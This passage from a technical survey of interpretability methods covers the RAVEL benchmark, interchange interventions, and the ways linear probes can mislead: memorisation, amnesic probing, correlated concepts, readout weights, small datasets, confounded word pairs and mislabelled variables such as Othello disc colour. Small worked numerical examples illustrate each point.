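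*RAVEL* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) turned this into a benchmark with five types of entity: cities, Nobel laureates, verbs, physical objects and occupations. Each type has 563 to 3,552 entities, four to six attributes (such as the past tense form for verbs), and 50 to 150 prompt templates. Researchers generally use only prompts that the model answers correctly, so they know what it should predict with and without a successful edit. Separate test sets contain new entities or new templates.

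The Cause score is the share of edits that change the target attribute to its new value. The Iso score is the share of predictions for other attributes that stay the same. The final score is their average. For example, a feature that changes the continent in 80 per cent of cases and leaves the other attributes alone in 70 per cent scores 0.75. An edit that does nothing scores about 0.5, as in the editing test that Korznikov and colleagues used. Replacing the whole representation of Paris with that of Tokyo would also score about 0.5, because it would change every attribute.

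On Llama-2-7B, Huang and colleagues' own extension of distributed alignment search performed best of the methods they compared. The original method learns a rotation of the activation space so that exchanging some of the rotated coordinates has the desired effect on the output. The extension also trains the rotation so that the exchange leaves other attributes unchanged. It therefore optimises the benchmark's own criterion, though on different entities or templates. The autoencoder learned 16,384 features without labels, and a classifier then selected those relevant to each attribute. The autoencoder was also at a disadvantage because decoding its features loses some of the information in an activation, while a rotation preserves all of it.

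According to Mueller and colleagues, results from RAVEL, AxBench and the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (another large collection of such tests) suggest that autoencoders are generally worse than simple supervised methods.

Exchanging values keeps each feature within its natural range but can still produce unnatural combinations. If we give Paris the continent of Tokyo and leave its country as France, no ordinary text would correspond to the result. It is also unclear what a perfect edit should do here, because a country determines its continent. If a model infers the continent from the country, editing the country should change both, but the Iso score would count that as a failure. Huang and colleagues accept that some attributes may not be separable and regard this as informative about how the model organises its knowledge. The grammar's concepts are easier to interpret because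 they vary independently, so there is no reason to expect a change in tense to change the sentiment.

### An edit through an unused route

Even a successful exchange of natural values can be misleading. Lamsiyah and colleagues describe a counterexample by Makelov and colleagues in which an edit changes the output through a route the model does not normally use. An example with two coordinates, a and b, can illustrate this.

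Suppose that a is 1 for past-tense text and −1 for present-tense text, but later layers don't use it. Suppose also that b is 0 for all ordinary text, but changing it would affect later layers. The tense information the model uses is in another component, c, which is 1 for past and −1 for present, and which we leave unchanged. The log-odds of a past-tense verb are 3b + 2c, so they are −2 for ordinary present-tense text.

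Now we exchange values along the diagonal direction (1, 1)/√2, which predicts tense perfectly because its value is 1/√2 for every past-tense text and −1/√2 for every present-tense text. Replacing the present-tense value with the past-tense one changes (a, b) from (−1, 0) to (0, 1). The log-odds rise from −2 to 3 × 1 + 2 × (−1) = 1, and the model writes a past-tense verb. The direction matches the concept and controls the output when set to values it naturally takes, but the model doesn't use it to represent tense.

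Exchanging the two coordinates separately can expose the problem. Exchanging a has no effect because later layers ignore it, and exchanging b has no effect because its value is the same in both texts. The edit along the diagonal direction works only because it turns a difference in a into a change in b.

A direction can contain a component that the later layers ignore and still be worth keeping. Suppose instead that a and b are both 1 for past-tense text and both −1 for present-tense text. The diagonal direction still contains the ignored component a, but exchanging the value along the diagonal now turns (−1, −1) into (1, 1), which is exactly the activation of a past-tense text. Exchanging b alone has the same effect on the output. Real cases can fall in between. If b varies only from −0.1 to 0.1, the exchange along the diagonal sets it to 1.0, ten times its usual value. Whether b counts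 as unused is then a matter of degree, and the best check is to compare the edited value with the range that ordinary text produces.

Some methods are more prone to this problem than others. In the example where b is always 0, the difference between the average activations of past-tense and present-tense text points along a alone. Steering with it would have no effect, which is correct because the model doesn't use a. A method that searches for the direction that changes the output most reliably can find the diagonal instead. Distributed alignment search trains on the success of its edits, so a good score from it on an interchange test is weaker evidence about the model's normal computation than the same score from a direction fitted without using the output.

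## When is the supervised estimate itself wrong?

So far, supervised estimates have mostly served as the standard for testing autoencoder features. But a probe is a model fitted to limited data, and it can be wrong about the network even when every label is accurate. A correct feature then gets a low score. The possible errors have different causes, so each needs its own check.

### Learning the task without the network

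A probe can learn a concept from its training labels even when the network hasn't computed it. For example, if an activation only identifies the current word, the probe can memorise that "drove" and "walked" are past tense and become very accurate, although the network has computed nothing about tense.

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to measure this. They trained probes to assign one of 45 parts of speech to each word, using activations from ELMo, a language model from 2018. For the control task, they gave every distinct word a random tag and kept it wherever the word occurred, so "drove" might always count as an adjective. To succeed, a probe has to recognise the word and remember its tag. Selectivity is the accuracy on the real task minus the accuracy on the control task:

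| Probe | Real task (%) | Control task (%) | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Linear, restricted to rank 10 | 97.0 | 64.0 | 33.0 |
| One hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The large hidden layer added 0.1 points of accuracy on the real task and more than 20 points of memorisation. The larger probe also often mistagged the word ending in "s" as a plural name in names such as "Environmental Systems Co." Hewitt and Liang suspect that it combined separate cues for plurals and for names, which would mean that the probe, not the network, did the combining. Smaller hidden layers, fewer training examples and a penalty on large weights all improved selectivity. Dropout, the most popular way to restrain a probe, did not reliably improve it.

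Control accuracy also depends on the representation. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), a prompt-based probe reached 74.5 per cent on a similar control task, only 19.8 points below its accuracy on the real task. By this measure it was the least selective probe in the comparison, which contradicted the paper's other tests. Control tasks rest on the assumption that the representation contains nothing about the random tags, so that all the control accuracy comes from the probe. But the representation supplies the word's identity, so the probe only has to learn which tag goes with each word.

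A probe can memorise more than words, so the control has to match the shortcut available in the data. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses probes on Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B to predict whether a hidden state from the model's written reasoning will work when researchers patch it into another run. States from early in the reasoning work more often, so a probe could do well just by detecting position. One of the study's controls therefore shuffles the labels among states at the same position. All 50 probes in the main analysis beat this control, by an average of 0.28 AUC for Llama and 0.26 for Qwen.

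### Removing a concept to see whether the network uses it

Selectivity is not evidence that the network uses the concept. To test whether a network uses a property, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, removed the property from the activations of BERT, a model trained to fill in missing words, and measured how well BERT still predicted words. They trained a linear classifier for the property and projected the activations onto the directions the classifier doesn't use. They repeated this with new classifiers until a new one did hardly better than always guessing the most common label. As a control, they removed the same number of random directions.

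BERT's accuracy at predicting words was about 94 per cent before any removal. The results were:

| Property | Probe accuracy (%) | Most common label (%) | Directions removed | Word prediction after removal (%) | After random removal (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 76.0 | 11.4 | 738 | 7.1 | 12.3 |
| Part of speech, fine | 89.5 | 13.2 | 585 | 12.3 | 56.5 |
| Part of speech, coarse | 92.3 | 31.8 | 264 | 61.9 | 89.7 |
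| Type of name | 93.5 | 86.1 | 133 | 83.1 | 92.6 |
| Start of phrase | 85.1 | 59.3 | 36 | 94.2 | 93.8 |
| End of phrase | 83.1 | 58.5 | 22 | 94.3 | 93.9 |

Probes could detect phrase boundaries, but removing this information did no harm. Across the six properties, the rank correlation between probe accuracy and the effect of removal was only about 0.09. The test for grammatical relations is hard to interpret because it left only 30 of BERT's 768 dimensions, and removing random directions did nearly as much damage.

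These predictions were for words that BERT could see. When the word was masked, as it is in training, removing information about phrase boundaries lowered accuracy by 0.8 and 1.5 points, while removing random directions lowered it by 0.2 and 0.4. Whether the model uses a property can therefore depend on what it has to predict.

The procedure removes only what a linear classifier can find. According to *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability* (2024), a probe can often recover the removed property in a later layer, because the remaining layers are not linear. Non-linear methods may remove more, but they risk damaging other information, so a drop in performance is no longer good evidence that the model used the property.

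### A correlated concept in the probe's weights

A probe may also use a second concept that helps to predict the one it was trained to detect. Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022), in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, proved that this can happen even when the first concept's own features are enough for perfect accuracy.

For example, suppose activations have one coordinate for tense and one for storytelling, and that these four kinds of text are equally common:

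| Text | Tense coordinate | Storytelling coordinate |
|---|---|---|
| Past, story | 1 | 1 |
| Present, no story | −1 | −1 |
| Past, no story | 3 | −1 |
| Present, story | −3 | 1 |

The sign of the tense coordinate classifies every text correctly. But on data that a plane can separate, logistic regression without a penalty converges to the plane with the widest margin. If the probe uses tense alone, the nearest texts are at a distance of 1 from the plane. If it weights both coordinates equally, all four texts are at a distance of √2, so it learns to weight storytelling as much as tense. This happens although the two labels are uncorrelated in this example, because the storytelling coordinate only has to classify the texts nearest the boundary correctly, here the first two.

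This also affects amnesic probing. Suppose a storytelling classifier uses only the second coordinate, and so classifies all four texts correctly without using tense. Removing the probe's direction turns the first two texts into (0, 0) and the others into (2, −2) and (−2, 2). The classifier now does no better than chance on the two texts at (0, 0), so its accuracy falls from 100 to 75 per cent. Under amnesic probing, this drop would wrongly count as evidence that the classifier used tense.

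Kumar and colleagues found such false alarms in trained networks. They first trained classifiers on data in which the unwanted concept had only one value, so the classifiers could not use it. One classifier judged whether a sentence contradicts another, and the unwanted concept was the presence of negation words. Removing that concept should not have affected accuracy, but it eventually reduced it to chance whenever the task and concept labels were correlated. In a synthetic task where the two labels agreed 80 per cent of the time, stopping the removal as soon as accuracy fell left the classifier more dependent on the unwanted concept than before.

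Elazar and colleagues anticipated part of this problem. After removing a property, they gave the model the true labels for it and retrained the output layer. For coarse parts of speech, word-prediction accuracy rose from 61.9 to 97.3 per cent, so the loss of that property can account for the damage. For grammatical relations, accuracy recovered only to 73.8 per cent, so the procedure had probably removed other information too. Retraining with labels raises accuracy by 3 or 4 points even when nothing has been removed.

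A researcher who suspects that a probe relies on a particular second concept can test it on cases where the two concepts don't occur together as usual, such as past-tense text that tells no story. Kumar and colleagues compare the probe's accuracy on these cases with the accuracy of a probe trained on data in which the second concept never varies. If the two probes score 60 and 90 per cent, the spuriousness score is 1 − 60/90, or 0.33. The test requires labels for both concepts, so it can't detect a confounder that nobody has thought of.

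### Readout weights and the concept's direction

The example with tense and storytelling directions 60 degrees apart showed that the best weights for measuring a concept can differ from the concept's direction. The second variable doesn't have to be a concept. Suppose an activation has the two coordinates

h = (z + n, n)

where z is 1 for past tense and −1 for present tense, and n varies independently of tense. Changing the tense moves the activation along (1, 0). But the best readout has the weights (1, −1), because subtracting the second coordinate from the first cancels n and leaves exactly z. The two directions have a cosine of 0.71. If the first coordinate were z + 3n, the best weights would be (1, −3), and the cosine would be only 0.32.

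Haufe and colleagues made this point about brain imaging in 2014. A classifier can give a large weight to a location that contains no signal of interest, because measuring the noise there helps to subtract it elsewhere. They correct for this by multiplying the weights by the covariance matrix of the measurements. If z has variance 1 and n has variance σ², the covariance matrix of h has rows (1 + σ², σ²) and (σ², σ²). Multiplying it by (1, −1) gives (1, 0), the correct direction. Pahde and colleagues later applied the same argument to concept activation vectors, which are classifier weights used as concept directions, mostly in image models.

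An autoencoder feature also has two vectors. Its encoder vector can be compared with the probe's weights, and its decoder vector with the corrected direction or the difference between the past-tense and present-tense averages. In this example, even a perfect feature would score 0.71 if its decoder vector were compared with the probe's weights. Liu and colleagues avoid this problem in their test of sparse autoencoders on the 27 concepts, where they match features to concepts by correlating each feature's activation with a probe's output.

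### Fewer words than dimensions

In d dimensions, a plane can separate up to d + 1 points however they are labelled, unless the points are in a special arrangement. In two dimensions, for example, a line can separate any labelling of three points that are not on one line. Liu and colleagues' 27 concepts have between 4 and 228 word pairs, so each probe has at most 456 words to fit, and even the smallest model they used, Pythia-70M, has 512 dimensions. A linear probe could therefore probably fit random labels for these words perfectly, so its accuracy on the training words is not evidence about the network.

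Separable data also make the size of the logits arbitrary. If a classifier already labels every word correctly, doubling its weights makes it more confident and lowers its loss, so there is no finite solution without a penalty on the weights. With a penalty, the probe's confidence depends on the strength the researcher chooses. For example, suppose a probe is fitted to a single pair of words whose activations are 2 apart. With the default penalty in scikit-learn, the software that Liu and colleagues used, the fitted log-odds are ±0.67, or a probability of 0.66 for the correct label. With a penalty a hundred times weaker, the log-odds are ±3.9 and the probability is 0.98.

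This matters for a method that treats the logits as estimates of a log-posterior. Liu and colleagues describe using the same word pairs to train the probe and to score the features in their autoencoder test. With so few words, the fitted logits may do little more than reproduce the labels, in which case matching them is no evidence that a feature follows the posterior. The pronoun concept ("he, his"), which has only four pairs and so eight labels, had some of the highest correlations, from 0.87 to 0.995 across four types of autoencoder and three model sizes. With 32,768 features to choose from, at least one can easily match eight labels by chance.

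Cross-fitting is a better procedure. The researcher trains the probe on some of the pairs, records its logits for the rest, and repeats this with different splits until every pair has been left out once. Both words of a pair have to stay on the same side of the split, as do all copies of a repeated word. The researcher can then choose the penalty that gives the lowest loss on the words left out. The chain-of-thought study cross-fits its probes this way. Lamsiyah and colleagues also count calibration tests and checks for data leakage among the stronger kinds of evidence that a feature predicts a concept.

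### Balanced pairs and rare concepts

As noted earlier, a probe trained on balanced pairs leaves out a constant, the log-odds of the concept in ordinary text. For the tenses, this constant was only 0.4. For a concept that occurs in 1 per cent of texts, it is log(0.01/0.99), or −4.6, which changes the probabilities considerably:

| Probability from the balanced probe | Correct probability |
|---|---|
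| 0.12 | 0.001 |
| 0.50 | 0.01 |
| 0.88 | 0.07 |
| 0.98 | 0.36 |

The constant doesn't change which texts rank highest or affect a correlation between log-odds. It matters when someone uses the probe as a detector, since nearly two thirds of the texts it rates at 0.98 would be false alarms. It also matters for correlations between probabilities. Over the four rows of the table, the correct probabilities correlate at only 0.73 with those of the balanced probe, so a perfect feature would look mediocre. Liu and colleagues say in one place that they correlate the exponential of each feature with the probe's probability, and in another that they correlate it with the probe's logit, so it is unclear how much this affects their scores.

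Adding the constant back is easy if we know how often the concept occurs in ordinary text. But the correction is valid only if examples of each value of the concept look the same in the training set as in ordinary text, which is doubtful when the training set is a list of isolated words.

### Pairs that differ in more than one way

The paired words also differ in ways other than the labelled concept. German capitalises nouns, so the French–German pair "ami, Freund" changes capitalisation as well as language, and capitalisation is another of the 27 concepts ("always, Always"). "Bus, seats" is supposed to go from a thing to its part, but it also goes from singular to plural. "Bad, terrible" is supposed to go from a frequent word to an infrequent one, but the second word is also stronger in meaning.

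Length and tokenisation can cause similar problems. In pairs such as "according, accordingly", the adverb is always longer. If the tokeniser splits it and the researcher records the activation at the last piece, the probe may only need to recognise a token such as "ly". Features matched this concept well, with correlations of 0.80 to 0.94, but a feature for the ending would presumably match it as well as a feature for adverbs.

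Liu and colleagues' checks with split halves and shuffled labels do not detect unintended differences such as capital letters and adverb endings. These occur in both halves, and their link to the labels disappears when the labels are shuffled, as it would for the intended concept. A simple test is to train a classifier on only length, word frequency, capitalisation and number of tokens. If it predicts the labels about as well as the probe does, the pairs can't show that the probe has found the concept. The researcher then needs examples in which the unintended difference is absent or reversed, such as German verbs, which are not normally capitalised.

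### Labels that divide the world differently

Accurate labels can also describe the wrong variable. The best-known case involves Othello, a board game played with black and white discs, one colour per player. In 2022, Li and colleagues trained a network to predict legal moves from game records, then trained probes to recover whether each square was black, white or empty. Linear probes did poorly and non-linear ones did well, which suggested that the network did not represent the board linearly. In 2023, Nanda and colleagues found that linear probes did well when the labels classed discs as "mine" or "yours", relative to the player about to move.

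The original labels failed because colour combines two variables. Let m be 1 for a disc that belongs to the player about to move and −1 for an opponent's disc, and let t be 1 if black is about to move and −1 if white is. The disc is black when m × t = 1. If all four combinations are equally common, half of the black discs have m = 1 and half have m = −1. The same is true of t, so neither variable alone carries any information about colour. If the activations contain m and t along separate directions, the best logistic regression for colour has weights of zero. A perfect feature for "mine" would also have zero correlation with "black", so anyone who took colour as the ground truth would reject it.

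A non-linear probe that does much better than a linear one is a warning sign, though the control tasks show that memorisation can produce the same gap. A more specific test is to split the data by another variable. In this example, a linear probe trained only on positions with black to move would succeed, and one trained only on positions with white to move would have the same weights with the opposite sign.

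Something similar could happen with tense. In "Tomorrow she will say that she drove", "drove" is in the past tense, but the driving may not have happened yet. A network might represent when events happen relative to one another, and a feature for that would not match the grammatical labels on sentences like this.

### Is the supervised estimate an upper bound?

Liu and colleagues suggest that supervised methods such as linear probing can serve as an upper bound for evaluating autoencoders. Theory and experiments partly support this. With unlimited labelled data, no linear function of the activation can predict the labels with lower cross-entropy loss than the best linear probe, as long as the test data come from the same distribution. Probes also outperformed autoencoders on average across the 113 datasets of Kantamneni and colleagues, and in the planted data of *SynthSAEBench*. But an autoencoder's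 encoder is not linear, so it can in principle compute something a linear probe can't. And with few labels, or with test data that break a correlation the probe relied on, even another linear function could do better.

The claim is weaker still when the score is the correlation with the probe, because the probe then scores 1 however bad it is. Suppose the true log-odds have variance 1 and the probe adds an independent error with variance 0.25. A feature that matches the true log-odds perfectly scores 1/√1.25, or 0.89. A feature that copies the probe, errors included, scores 1, although its correlation with the truth is only 0.89. Liu and colleagues describe 1.0 as perfect recovery and report that the average correlations of all four types of autoencoder are below 0.8. How much of the gap between those averages and 1.0 is due to the autoencoders depends on how accurate the probes are.

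A second probe can help estimate the highest score we could expect from a perfect feature. If two probes have independent errors of the same size as in the example, their correlation with each other is 1/1.25, or 0.80, and the highest expected score is the square root of that, 0.89. This estimate is too high if the probes share an error. For example, two probes trained on different halves of the French–German list might both rely on capital letters.

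A feature should be compared with several different kinds of estimator. For tense, one could use a probe trained on sentences, the difference between the average activations for past and present, and the model's log-odds of "drove" versus "drives" as the next word. If the feature agrees with each of them about as well as they agree with one another, a disagreement with any single estimator is only weak evidence against the feature.

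*Concept Component Analysis* shows why a second kind of evidence is useful. On the 27 concepts, the best version of the paper's unsupervised method had average correlations of about 0.70 to 0.80 with the probes, compared with 0.60 to 0.70 for sparse autoencoders. Liu and colleagues interpret higher correlation as more accurate recovery of the concepts, but part of the advantage may come from the form of the features. Their method, unlike a standard autoencoder, does not set negative values to zero, so its features are more like the output of a linear probe. They also trained classifiers on the extracted features for the 113 datasets, where the reference is a label instead of a probe. With few training examples, their method often did better than the autoencoders, but the differences were not statistically significant. Its advantage was more consistent on the eight datasets whose test examples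 differ systematically from the training examples.

### Probes as judges of interventions

The same problem arises when a probe decides whether an intervention worked. *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?* (2024) scores interventions on completeness, which is how fully they change the target concept, and selectivity, which is how little they change other concepts. (This differs from Hewitt and Liang's selectivity.) Both scores run from 0 to 1, and reliability is their harmonic mean:

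reliability = 2 × completeness × selectivity / (completeness + selectivity)

An intervention that does nothing has a perfect selectivity of 1 but a completeness near 0, so its reliability is also near 0. Reliability is therefore a better measure than a simple average of the two, which would be about 0.5.

*Inference Time Causal Probing in LLMs* (2026) applies these scores to Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Pythia-70M. It measures selectivity by comparing a validation probe's probabilities for another concept before and after the edit. If they change from 0.8 and 0.2 to 0.6 and 0.4, the total-variation distance is 0.2. The largest possible shift from the starting point is 0.8, so selectivity is 1 − 0.2/0.8, or 0.75. With a completeness of 1, reliability would be 0.86. The paper reports that its own method has perfect completeness and, on most tests, higher reliability than three alternatives. Two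 of these, FGSM and PGD, come from research on fooling classifiers with small changes to their inputs.

An intervention can change a probe's score without a corresponding change in the model's output, as noted for the steering tests of Mueller and colleagues. A second probe may not reveal this. Take the activation h = (z + n, n) again, and suppose later layers use only the first coordinate. For a past-tense text, z is 1. Adding (0, 2) to the activation changes the probe's score from 1 to −1, so the probe now classifies the text as present tense. A second probe trained on new data would learn the same weights, (1, −1), and give the same classification. Completeness would be perfect, but the edit wouldn't change the model's output because the first coordinate stays the same.

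Fresh data protect against overfitting, but not against an error that every probe for the concept makes. That error would show up both in the model's own output and in the comparison with real counterfactual activations that Makelov and colleagues used. In this example, a real present-tense text with the same n has the activation (−1 + n, n), while the edit produced (1 + n, n + 2).
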